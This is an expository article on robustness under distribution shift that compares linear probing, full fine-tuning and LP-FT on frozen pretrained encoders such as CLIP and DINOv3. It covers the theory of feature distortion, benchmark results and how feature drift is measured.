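# Using frozen pretrained representations to improve robustness under distribution shift

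## Pretrained features and distribution shift

A pretrained model is a neural network trained on a large, broad dataset before being applied to a particular task. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model for its task and the data it receives in use. A tumour detector trained on slides from a few hospitals may do badly at another hospital, and a model trained to recognise animals in images from one set of camera traps may fail when the cameras move. One response is to keep most of a pretrained model fixed and train only a small part for the task, in the hope that regularities that held across the broad dataset will still hold when the inputs change.

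In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) trained networks to sort satellite images into 62 categories of land use, such as "hospital" or "impoverished settlement". The training images came from North America, while the test images also came from Africa and Europe.

Such a network has two parts, an encoder and a head. The encoder $g_B$, with parameters $B$, turns an image $x$ into a vector $g_B(x)$ of $k$ numbers called features. This vector is also called a representation or an embedding. The head turns the features into a prediction. A linear head with weights $v$ computes $f(x) = v^\top g_B(x)$, a weighted sum of the features. With 62 categories, the head has one weight vector for each category, and the network predicts the category with the highest score.

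A frozen encoder keeps its pretrained parameters, $B_0$, while training on the new task updates other parameters. Linear probing trains only a linear head, $v$. Full fine-tuning uses gradient descent to update both $v$ and the encoder parameters $B$, which start at $B_0$. The difference matters for places the training images do not cover. If a feature responds to unpaved roads and the North American training images contain few of them, linear probing leaves that feature unchanged, while fine-tuning may change it or the features around it.

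The features usually come from the encoder's last layer, but earlier layers can also supply them. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compares linear probes at every depth of an image encoder. It finds that the last layer performs well on data close to the pretraining data, and that the middle layers improve relative to it as the shift grows. This evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison ranks datasets by fine-tuning accuracy as a proxy for shift size, and accuracy can be low for other reasons.

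### Kinds of shift

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source as the task's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different source. Here, the ID data are new images of North America, and the OOD data are images of Africa and Europe. Both terms are defined relative to the task's training data, not the pretraining data, so an African image is OOD for a classifier trained on North America even if the encoder saw thousands of African images during pretraining. The case for fixed features relies on this broader pretraining. Kumar and colleagues assume in their theory that one set of features works for both ID and OOD data and that pretraining has nearly found it, which is plausible when the pretraining data cover both.

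*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, describes data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, cameras or regions, each with its own distribution. In a new-domain shift, which the paper calls domain generalization, the test domains do not appear in training. In a subpopulation shift, all the test domains appear in training but in different proportions, and performance is usually measured by accuracy on the domain where the model does worst. The same satellite image collection can be used to study both. Kumar and colleagues created a new-domain shift by leaving Africa out of training. The WILDS version trains on images from all regions and tests on later years, and a standard model still scored 55.3% on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa.

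A model can also fail because a cue that correlated with the label in training no longer does. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs in which 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. A model that relies on this spurious correlation between animal and setting will do badly once the proportions reverse, even though the training set included every type of photograph in the new data. The paper calls this an in-support shift. A move from daytime to night-time photographs is out-of-support, because the training set contained nothing like the new images.

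The fourth kind of shift is the corruption of otherwise ordinary images by noise, blur, simulated fog or heavy compression. The standard test is ImageNet-C, built from ImageNet, the labelled photograph collection used in much of this research. Corruptions are popular because they are easy to produce and control, but robustness to them does not always carry over to natural shifts. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes was at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and even that did not help every time.

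### How encoders are pretrained

The oldest pretraining method trains a network to predict the labelled class of each image, then uses the layers below its head as the encoder. ImageNet has 1.28 million labelled training images in 1,000 classes, while Google's internal JFT collection has billions.

Self-supervision needs no labels, because the training signal comes from the images themselves. In Meta's DINO family of encoders, a student network takes one crop of an image and learns to reproduce a teacher network's output for another crop. The teacher is a running average of the student's own past weights. The student has to extract what the crops have in common, which tends to be the object or scene and not the exact pixels. A second objective hides patches of the image and trains the student to match the teacher's features for them. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) scaled this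 method to an encoder of 6.7 billion parameters. Its main training set holds 1.7 billion images, selected from about 17 billion public Instagram images to cover visual concepts evenly.

Image–text matching uses captions as its training signal. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, the best-known system of this type, which was trained on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce vectors in the same space. For a batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the $N$ true pairings and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ false ones. CLIP used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with its own caption and 32,767 others.

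Language models learn by next-token prediction, which means predicting the word or word-piece that follows a stretch of text. The vectors the model computes at each position serve as features. The encoder and head are less distinct here, because a user can state many tasks in words and read the answer from the model's ordinary output, without adding a new head. Radford and colleagues took this success with raw text as their precedent for images.

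Siméoni and colleagues compared the three image methods by freezing every encoder and training a linear head on ImageNet. The test sets include ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions; ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that an older network misclassified; and ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual settings. The image–text encoders are Meta's Perception Encoder and Google's SigLIP 2. The evaluation of the supervised encoder, ViT-22B, followed a somewhat different protocol, so its row is only roughly comparable with the others.

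| Pretraining | Encoder | ImageNet (ID) | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C (error, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | ViT-22B | 89.5 | 94.3 | 83.8 | 74.3 | – |
| Image–text | Perception Encoder | 89.3 | 92.2 | 89.0 | 80.2 | 22.7 |
| Image–text | SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 92.2 | 84.6 | 78.6 | 30.0 |
| Self-supervision | DINOv2 | 87.3 | 81.1 | 81.7 | 66.4 | 24.1 |
| Self-supervision | DINOv3 | 88.4 | 91.1 | 86.9 | 79.0 | 19.6 |

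Self-supervised encoders used to trail on this kind of test, but DINOv3 has nearly closed the gap. It improves on DINOv2 by 1.1 points on ImageNet and 12.6 on ObjectNet, which shows that two frozen encoders can perform almost equally on ID data and very differently outside it. The corruption column also ranks the encoders differently from the other columns, consistent with the older finding about synthetic shifts.

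### Zero-shot classification with CLIP

CLIP can classify images for a task without any training on it, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes each class name into a short sentence, such as a variant of "a satellite photo of a {label}" for satellite images. The text encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and the image encoder does the same for the image. The model then computes the cosine similarity between the image vector and each class vector, multiplies it by a scale learned in pretraining, and converts the results into probabilities. Because the class vectors stay the same for every image, they act as the weights of a linear head on the frozen image encoder, made from text instead of labelled examples.

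The wording of the text prompt affects accuracy. On ImageNet, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points by writing "A photo of a {label}." instead of the class name alone, and a further 3.5 by averaging the text vectors of 80 different sentences. Their best model reached 76.2% accuracy, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network trained on all 1.28 million labelled images.

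Results were much poorer on specialised images such as satellite photographs. On EuroSAT, a satellite dataset, a linear head trained on one labelled image per class beat the zero-shot head, which is built from text. Both heads used the same features, so the features contained information that the zero-shot head missed. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, zero-shot CLIP scored 88%, below a simple classifier trained on raw pixels, and a search of the pretraining data found almost no images resembling the digits. Broad pretraining helps with the kinds of images it includes. Siméoni and colleagues later used their method to train a separate encoder on satellite imagery.

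### Effective robustness

Raw OOD accuracy is a poor measure of robustness because models that are more accurate on the standard test set tend to be more accurate on shifted data too. In an example from Taori and colleagues, model A scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. Model B is more accurate on the shifted data, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for model A.

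Their remedy is to ask how a model compares with ordinary models of the same ID accuracy. They plot shifted against standard accuracy for many models trained without special measures, after passing both through the logit function, $\operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. The points then fall close to a line, and the line gives a baseline

$$\beta(x) = \operatorname{logit}^{-1}\big(w \operatorname{logit}(x) + b\big).$$

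Effective robustness is the actual OOD accuracy minus this prediction, $\rho = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{ood}} - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{id}})$. Suppose the fit gives $w = 1$ and $b = -1$. The baseline for a model with 80% ID accuracy is then 59.5%, so model A has an effective robustness of 15.5 points. The baseline for a model with 90% ID accuracy is 76.8%, so model B has an effective robustness of −0.8 points, which means its OOD accuracy is about what its ID accuracy predicts. Taori and colleagues pair this measure with relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy caused by an intervention, because a method could raise $\rho$ while lowering both accuracies.

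Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP had high effective robustness, shrinking the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under natural shift by up to 75%. When they trained a linear head on the same frozen features with ImageNet's labels, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly and most of the effective robustness disappeared. Freezing the encoder therefore does not guarantee robustness, because a head fitted to one distribution can lose much of the robustness that the features make possible.

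The size of CLIP's original advantage is in dispute. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, point out that ImageNet is not ID data for a model that never trained on it. They compared ImageNet models with CLIP-style models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models seemed more robust when ImageNet was the ID test set, but the ImageNet models did when the test set came from YFCC. When they predicted OOD accuracy from both ID test sets at once, the apparent gains of CLIP-like models shrank. Claims of effective robustness for a pretrained encoder therefore depend on which ID test set was used.

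The measure also fails when every model is near the ceiling on ID data. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift* (2026), a study of encoders for blood-cell images, finds it uninformative for models whose ID scores are all near 99%. The differences between these scores are too small to predict much about the differences under shift.

### From frozen to fully fine-tuned

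The methods for adapting an encoder form a range, according to how much of the pretrained model may move.

Zero-shot use involves no training on the task's data, so it cannot overfit to that data, but its accuracy depends on how well the pretraining matches the task. Linear probing trains a head on the labelled examples and leaves the features unchanged, so the head can use only distinctions the features already make. Adapters, small trainable modules inserted into a frozen network, let the model compute new combinations of old features, but the added parameters can fit the training distribution too closely. Anchoring trains the encoder under a penalty or constraint that keeps it near the pretrained model. It is meant to give some of the gain on the task without damaging the features, but a penalty that is too strong can prevent the gain. When Radford and colleagues tried to anchor a trained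 head to CLIP's zero-shot head, their search for the best setting often selected a penalty so heavy that the trained head was almost identical to the zero-shot one. Full fine-tuning fits the task best but can lower OOD accuracy, as it did on the satellite images. LP-FT, which trains a linear probe and then fine-tunes the whole model starting from that head, is meant to keep the better fit while disturbing the features less.

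For object detection, Siméoni and colleagues trained a 100-million-parameter detector on top of a frozen DINOv3 encoder. It scored 65.6 on COCO, a standard detection benchmark, and 66.4 on COCO-O, which has the same classes under six kinds of distribution shift. The best fully fine-tuned detector in their comparison scored 65.3 and 64.0. The competing detectors used different, smaller encoders, so the lead cannot be attributed to freezing alone.

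Keeping pretrained features frozen can reduce accuracy in physics simulation. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) examines networks that approximate the solutions of partial differential equations, such as those for fluid flow. Training only the head and the normalisation layers, 0.05% of the weights, did no better than training from scratch. Adding adapters worth a further 5% of parameters to an otherwise frozen network reduced the error in one test to 0.0412, compared with 0.0387 for full fine-tuning. The pretrained features were useful there, but a small head could not extract the useful information from them.

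### Model drift and domain gap

"Distance between features" can mean either model drift or domain gap, and confusing the two leads to wrong conclusions. Model drift is the difference between the features that two versions of a model compute for the same inputs. For example, one can pass an image of Nairobi through the encoder before and after fine-tuning and compare the two vectors. Domain gap is the difference between the features that a single model computes for two sets of inputs, such as images of North America and images of Africa.

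Drift and domain gap also require different measurements. Each image has a vector from before and a vector from after, so one can measure drift as the distance between them, averaged over images. For domain gap, one has to compare two whole sets of vectors, because no African image is the counterpart of a particular American one.

Freezing an encoder keeps its drift at zero but leaves its domain gap unchanged. In the blood-cell study, a linear head on a frozen general-purpose encoder, DINOv2, had a macro-F1 (a score averaged over cell types, with a maximum of 1) of 0.987 on images from the source it was trained on and 0.497 on images from an unfamiliar scanner. The encoder had not drifted, but the new images' features fell where the head could not classify them reliably. Fine-tuning can change both drift and the domain gap. If it moves the features of American images further than those of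 African ones, for example, the encoder drifts and the gap between the regions changes.

Researchers also measure model drift inside the encoder instead of in its output features. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) compares the attention maps of fine-tuned CLIP encoders with those of the pretrained original. These maps record how strongly the network weights each part of an image.

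A model with small drift may still be unsafe to use in Africa, and a large domain gap does not mean that fine-tuning has harmed the model. Whether to keep an encoder frozen depends on when frozen features help, how drift and domain gap are measured and what they predict, and whether benefits found with photographs carry over to medical images, robot control and language.

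## Why fine-tuning can damage good features

Researchers concerned with distribution shift had mostly used full fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues found that it can reduce out-of-distribution accuracy, which they attributed to training the head and the encoder at the same time. Training changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data and leaves the features of other inputs closer to their pretrained values. The head learns to fit the changed features, so it fits the others poorly. They called this feature distortion, proved that it occurs in a small linear network, and then looked for it in deep networks.

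### The two-layer linear model

In the linear model, the encoder is a matrix $B$ that turns an input $x$ of $d$ numbers into $k$ features, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. A linear head $v$ then gives the prediction $f(x) = v^\top B x$. The correct output is $y = v_\star^\top B_\star x$, with the same features $B_\star$ for both ID and OOD inputs, so the true weights on the raw inputs are $w_\star = B_\star^\top v_\star$. Pretraining produces an encoder $B_0$ within distance $\epsilon$ of $B_\star$, up to a rotation. The distance ignores rotations because rotating the features and the head together leaves every prediction the same.

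Let the rows of $X$ be the training inputs and $Y$ their labels. The training loss is $\|XB^\top v - Y\|^2$, and its gradient with respect to the encoder is

$$\nabla_B \hat L = 2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X.$$

The matrix $X$ is the last factor in the gradient, so each row of the gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs. If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to all the training inputs, then $Xu = 0$, so the gradient applied to $u$ is zero and $Bu$ keeps its pretrained value however long training runs. $Bu$ does change for directions inside the span of the training inputs (everything one can reach by scaling and adding them). The head could compensate if fine-tuning multiplied all the features by the same factor, but it cannot when the features change along some directions and not others.

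The head normally starts at zero or at random values, so it has to change a lot during training. Gradient descent reduces the error by changing the head $v$ and the encoder $B$ at the same time. With very small steps, $vv^\top - BB^\top$ stays constant throughout training, so the head cannot grow without a matching change in the encoder.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two inputs and one feature, and the true weights are $(1, 1)$, so that $y = x_1 + x_2$. The pretrained encoder is $b = (0.707, 0.707)$, which points in the right direction, so a head of $v = 1.414$ recovers the true weights. The training set has a single point, $(1, 0)$, with label 1. The head starts at 0.

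Linear probing keeps $b$ fixed and solves $0.707v = 1$, which gives $v = 1.414$ and overall weights of $(1, 1)$. These weights are correct for every input, although the training data contained nothing about $x_2$.

Fine-tuning leaves $b_2$ at 0.707, because the training point is zero in that coordinate. The other two numbers change at the rates

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = 2(1 - vb_1)\,b_1, \qquad \frac{db_1}{dt} = 2(1 - vb_1)\,v.$$

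Multiplying the first equation by $v$ and the second by $b_1$ makes the right-hand sides equal, so $v^2 - b_1^2$ never changes. It starts at $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$, and training ends when $vb_1 = 1$, so $v = 0.884$ and $b_1 = 1.132$. The overall weights are then $(1,\ 0.884 \times 0.707)$, or about $(1, 0.62)$. The model fits its training point perfectly but outputs 0.62 for the input $(0, 1)$, where the correct answer is 1. The encoder supplied some of the increase that should have come from the head, but only in the first coordinate.

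Stopping early would be worse here. The head increases steadily from 0 to 0.884, so the weight on $x_2$ is below 0.62 at every earlier time.

LP-FT begins its second stage from the probe's solution, $v = 1.414$ with $b = (0.707, 0.707)$. The training error is already zero there, so both rates of change are zero. The features don't change, and the overall weights remain $(1, 1)$.

### The general lower bound

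Theorem 3.3 of Kumar and colleagues extends the argument to many dimensions. It assumes that the training inputs span $m$ dimensions, with $1 \le m < d - k$, and that the OOD inputs vary in every direction. At every time $t$ during fine-tuning, the expected squared error on OOD data, $L_{\text{ood}}$, then satisfies

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}(t)} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2} - \epsilon\right).$$

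Fine-tuning from a poor head leaves at least a certain amount of OOD error if the pretrained features are good and extend beyond the training data.

The term $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$ is the alignment error of the initial head $v_0$. It is large for a zero or random head and vanishes for a perfect one, and the bound shrinks as $\varphi^2$ does.

The cosine compares $R_0$, the input directions to which the pretrained features respond, with $S^\perp$, the directions perpendicular to all the training data. The angle $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle between them, where principal angles generalise the angle between two lines to spaces of more dimensions. If any direction in $R_0$ lies entirely within the span of the training data, the cosine is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

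The feature error $\epsilon$ enters with a minus sign, so the guarantee weakens as the pretrained features get worse. This is because the proof does not rule out that fine-tuning could happen to cancel the errors left by pretraining. The last factor, $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$, is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ and measures how much the OOD inputs vary in the direction where they vary least.

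The two-input example has too few dimensions to meet the condition on $m$, but adding a third input with a true weight of zero fixes that without changing the results. With $\Sigma$ equal to the identity matrix, the bound is 0.24, and the actual $\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}}$ is 0.38.

The proof shows that fine-tuning leaves errors on some inputs whether or not the head comes close to $v_\star$. Features outside the training span never change, so error there is low only if the head comes close to $v_\star$. The head starts far from $v_\star$, and because $vv^\top - BB^\top$ stays constant during training, a large change in the head brings a large change in the features inside the span, which causes errors there. The theorem guarantees errors in some directions outside the training data. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning produces errors in all of these directions, but they do not prove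 it.

A second theorem shows that as $B_0$ approaches $B_\star$, the ratio of linear probing's OOD error to fine-tuning's approaches zero. On ID data, fine-tuning has the lower error whenever the features are imperfect, because no linear head on $B_0$ can fit all the training data, while fine-tuning can adjust the features until one does.

LP-FT has less theoretical support. With perfect features, it has zero OOD error at every step, as in the example, but linear probing alone already achieves zero OOD error. For imperfect features, Kumar and colleagues could not prove an upper bound on LP-FT's error, so the case for using it in practice rests on experiments.

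### The ten-shift comparison

Kumar and colleagues trained on six datasets and tested on ten shifted ones. Besides the satellite images and ImageNet, they used CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, and DomainNet, where they trained on sketches and tested on photographs, paintings and clip art. In the other two datasets, the subtypes within classes differ between training and testing. In Living-17, for example, the "bear" class contains black bears and sloth bears in training and brown bears and polar bears in the test. The encoder was a CLIP vision transformer for ImageNet and a ResNet-50 with CLIP or self-supervised pretraining for the other datasets. The researchers chose learning rates and stopping times on ID validation data and used the OOD images only for the final evaluation.

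| Training data | OOD test | Fine-tuning (%) | Linear probing (%) | Probing minus fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL | 82.4 | 85.1 | +2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | −9.6 |
| Entity-30 | New subtypes | 60.7 | 63.2 | +2.5 |
| Living-17 | New subtypes | 77.8 | 82.2 | +4.4 |
| DomainNet sketches | Other styles | 55.5 | 79.7 | +24.2 |
| Satellite, North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | +4.6 |
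| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 71.5 | 69.7 | −1.8 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R | 52.4 | 70.6 | +18.2 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 | +5.9 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A | 27.8 | 45.7 | +17.9 |
| Average | | 59.3 | 66.2 | +6.9 |

Fine-tuning averaged 85.1% on ID data, and linear probing averaged 82.9%. LP-FT beat both methods on ID data, averaging 85.7%, and on OOD data, averaging 68.9%. Its OOD score was the best, or within the margin of error of the best, on all ten tests.

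Fine-tuning beat probing on two tests, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2. Both test sets were collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible, so the shift is very small. The linear theory gives no reason to expect fine-tuning to do harm there, since the test images lie mostly in directions that the training data cover.

Three tests (DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A) account for most of the average gap, and all three used CLIP encoders. DomainNet is unusual because fine-tuning was less accurate than probing on ID data as well (84.5% versus 89.4%). Kumar and colleagues suggest that its training set of about 20,000 images was too small, so part of the 24-point OOD gap on DomainNet may be due to ordinary overfitting.

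To test whether fine-tuning had simply gone on too long, the researchers chose the stopping point and learning rate using OOD accuracy itself, which nobody could do in practice. Average accuracy rose to 61.3% for fine-tuning and 67.1% for probing, so most of the gap remained. The satellite result reversed, with fine-tuning scoring 40.2% and probing 37.1%, although the margin of error on the fine-tuning score was about 3 points.

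These losses are relative to the accuracy that was possible with the pretrained features. On Living-17, the fine-tuned network still did almost 20 points better on the new subtypes than a network trained from scratch for 15 times as long, which reached 58.2%.

### Measured changes in the features

If feature distortion causes the loss of OOD accuracy, fine-tuning should move the features of ID images further than those of OOD images. Kumar and colleagues measured the distance between each image's feature vector before and after training. With fine-tuning on Living-17, the distance averaged 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. With linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT), it averaged 0.0011 and 0.0009, about a twentieth as much.

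ID features moved further than OOD features, as expected, but the difference is only about 13%, whereas in the linear model the features of inputs outside the training span do not move at all. Real OOD images are not perpendicular to the training images, and in a deep network nearly every parameter affects nearly every image. On the satellite data, OOD features moved further than ID features (0.056 against 0.049), yet fine-tuning did worse than probing under the normal stopping rule. Average distance is also a weak test of the mechanism, because two sets of features can move equally far in different directions, and a head that fits one set will then fail on the other. The much smaller movement under LP-FT is stronger evidence that the initial head matters.

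The theory requires good features as well as a large shift. Kumar and colleagues tested this on Living-17 by replacing the MoCo-v2 encoder with its weaker predecessor, MoCo-v1. Fine-tuning then beat probing on OOD data, 71% to 66%. This can happen because freezing also preserves errors in the features. If the pretrained features in the worked example pointed along $(1, 2)$ instead of $(1, 1)$, linear probing would fit the training point and end with weights of $(1, 2)$, giving an error of 1 on the input $(0, 1)$. Fine-tuning would end near $(1, 0.85)$, giving an error of only 0.15.

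LP-FT does not always recover all the OOD accuracy lost to fine-tuning either. In a repeat of the Living-17 test with CLIP encoders, LP-FT scored 77.0% on OOD data with a ResNet-50 and 86.1% with a vision transformer, while linear probing alone scored 78.6% and 87.6%. LP-FT was better on ID data in both cases, so choosing between them still involved a small trade-off.

### Simplicity bias

Small feature changes do not guarantee that a model relies on the right features. In *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) reran the comparison on CIFAR-10, DomainNet and Living-17. They also tested the models on corrupted images and measured calibration (how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and anomaly detection. The main result held on Living-17, where OOD accuracy was 81.2% for probing, 71.7% for fine-tuning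 and 82.6% for LP-FT. On DomainNet, LP-FT and probing performed equally well, and both did far better than fine-tuning.

On CIFAR-10, however, fine-tuning did better than LP-FT. It scored 89.6% on CIFAR-10.1 to LP-FT's 87.8%, the reverse of what Kumar and colleagues had found. It led by 74.3% to 69.2% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and was far better at detecting anomalies. LP-FT also changed the encoder more on CIFAR-10 than on any other dataset. Living-17, by contrast, is a subset of ImageNet, on which its encoder had been pretrained, so the features needed little change. Keeping features fixed harms performance least when pretraining has already covered the task.

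Trivedi and colleagues proposed a second cause of failure, simplicity bias, which is the tendency of neural networks to rely on simple cues, such as texture or background, even when a more complex cue predicts the label better. They studied it using "dominoes", images that join a CIFAR-10 photograph to a handwritten digit. The photograph determines the label, but the digit matches the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images. They then tested models on images with random digits to measure how much each model relied on the digit. They concluded that probing, fine-tuning and LP-FT are all susceptible to simplicity bias.

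This matters for LP-FT because its second stage stays close to the head found in the first. If that head depends on the digit, small updates preserve the dependence. The problem is a form of spurious correlation. The attempted remedy changes the probing stage, for instance by training the head on features perturbed to make its task harder. The modified versions improved accuracy and the other measures "to some extent".

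*Exploring the Design of Adaptation Protocols for Improved Generalization*, an earlier workshop paper by Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2022), measures the effect of such changes on models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL. Perturbing the features during probing and varying the images at random during fine-tuning raised the OOD accuracy of LP-FT from 86.6% to 92.2%, and its accuracy on corrupted images from 69.0% to 80.1%. Both accuracies rose even though the encoder was still fine-tuned, so the harm depends on how an encoder changes as well as on how much.

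### Later theory of LP-FT

The original proof covers linear encoders only. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, used the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats a network's outputs as linear in its parameters near the starting point. Under this approximation, one pass of training at learning rate $\eta$ changes the features of an input $x$ by

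$$g_{\text{after}}(x) - g_{\text{before}}(x) = \eta \sum_i \Theta(x, x_i)\, V_0^\top \delta_i.$$

Here $V_0$ is the matrix of head weights at the start, and $\delta_i$ is the difference between the correct label of training example $x_i$ and the predicted probabilities. The kernel $\Theta(x, x_i)$ measures how strongly a parameter update for $x_i$ affects the features of $x$. In a linear encoder the kernel is proportional to $x^\top x_i$, which is zero for perpendicular inputs, so the formula reproduces the result that directions outside the training data stay fixed. In a deep network the kernel will rarely be exactly zero, which fits the finding that OOD features move almost as far as ID features.

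Probing first reduces $\delta_i$, since the head already predicts well. It also enlarges the head, an effect the earlier account omitted. A head trained with the usual classification loss keeps growing because larger weights make correct predictions more confident. During probing, the size of the head rose from below 1 to about 25 on one text dataset and about 31 on another, but it stayed below 1 under ordinary fine-tuning. A large head turns a small change in the features into a large change in the output, so smaller changes to the encoder are enough. When Tomihari and Sato rescaled the head before fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model, larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes.

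The large head also makes the model overconfident. On one dataset, the largest gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 64 percentage points for LP-FT and 53 for fine-tuning. Dividing the outputs by a constant chosen on validation data cut these gaps to 14 and 26 points, respectively. The analysis covers a single pass through the data and assumes the network behaves almost linearly, which may not hold in full training.

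Both theories treat change mainly as a danger to features that are already sufficient. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) considers a task that needs a feature pretraining did not supply. The correct output is a sum of $m + 1$ nonlinear units. The pretrained network has learned $m$ of them and has one unused unit with tiny weights. Linear probing cannot represent the missing part, so it adjusts the weights on the $m$ old units to compensate. The resulting head is the best one for the old features but is wrong for the full task. LP-FT starts from this head and does not reach zero test error in this setting.

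Their alternative trains the head much faster than the encoder, so that the head is always the best one for the current features. In the mathematical limit, the old units stay still while the unused one turns towards the missing feature. The number of examples required grows in proportion to the input dimension and does not depend on $m$. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs, perpendicular features and a single missing unit, and it concerns error on the training distribution. Kumar and colleagues tested a practical version under distribution shift on Living-17, giving the head a learning rate ten times that of the encoder. This closed part of the OOD gap, but LP-FT did better.

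Whether fine-tuning refines old features or only reweights them also depends on the scale of the network's weights before pretraining. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) derive this in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* for diagonal linear networks, which have one hidden unit for each input. Many settings of the weights fit a small training set, and the initial scales determine which one gradient descent reaches. In some regimes gradient descent favours inputs that the pretraining task used, while in others pretraining has no influence. With smaller initial weights in the early layers, the network can both reuse its features and narrow them down to those the new task needs. This difference does not appear in the linear networks in Kumar and colleagues' proof, where gradient descent favours the same kind of solution at every scale. But Anguita and colleagues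 measure error only on the fine-tuning task, so a regime that does well in their analysis could still do badly on OOD data.

### Evidence from newer encoders

Kumar and colleagues expected the OOD gap between fine-tuning and probing to widen as pretrained features improved. Encoders released since then provide only indirect evidence. Siméoni and colleagues compared frozen encoders with one another, not with fine-tuned copies, so DINOv3's gains under shift show that features have improved but not whether the gap has widened.

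*DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026), a study of finding edited regions in photographs, reports that full fine-tuning on 5,123 images was unstable for the two smaller encoders and gave average F1 scores of 0.221 and 0.110 (1 is perfect). LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them, scored 0.350 on the encoder where full fine-tuning scored 0.221. The paper's explanation is that scarce data let fine-tuning overwrite what pretraining had learned. However, unstable optimisation could produce the same scores without distorting the features, and the comparison with LoRA does not show how a fully frozen encoder would have performed.

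Work on new settings still relies on the linear model. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) studies organisations that train a shared model without pooling their data and then adapt it locally. LP-FT consistently outperformed the other adaptation methods and reduced distortion, but the proofs use a two-layer linear network. *FACT* (2026) applies the same linear argument to choosing which examples to label for fine-tuning.

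Feature quality also depends on where the probe is attached. Under a large shift, the middle layers hold up better than the last one. Within those middle layers, *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) finds the richest features just after the activation function in the feedforward part. Kumar and colleagues probed only the end of the encoder, so their results may understate what a frozen network can do.

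## Measuring the distance between features

Model drift involves paired vectors and domain gap involves unpaired sets, so they need different formulas. Every formula is insensitive to some changes that may matter.

### Squared feature distance

The simplest measure of drift over inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is the mean squared feature distance,

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|g_B(x_i) - g_{B_0}(x_i)\|^2 .$$

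$D$ is sensitive to both rotation and scale. A quarter turn moves the feature vector $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, which adds 2 to the sum, although a head rotated the same way would make the same predictions. Doubling every feature makes $D$ equal to the mean squared length of the pretrained vectors, although halving the head's weights would cancel the change. $D$ is therefore a sensible measure when the old head stays in place, because that head would fail after a rotation, but it overstates the damage when a new head can adapt.

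The value of $D$ also depends on the scale of the features. Kumar and colleagues found an average distance of 0.0188 on Living-17, which could be large for one encoder and negligible for another. Dividing $D$ by the mean squared length of the pretrained features gives a fraction that is comparable across encoders.

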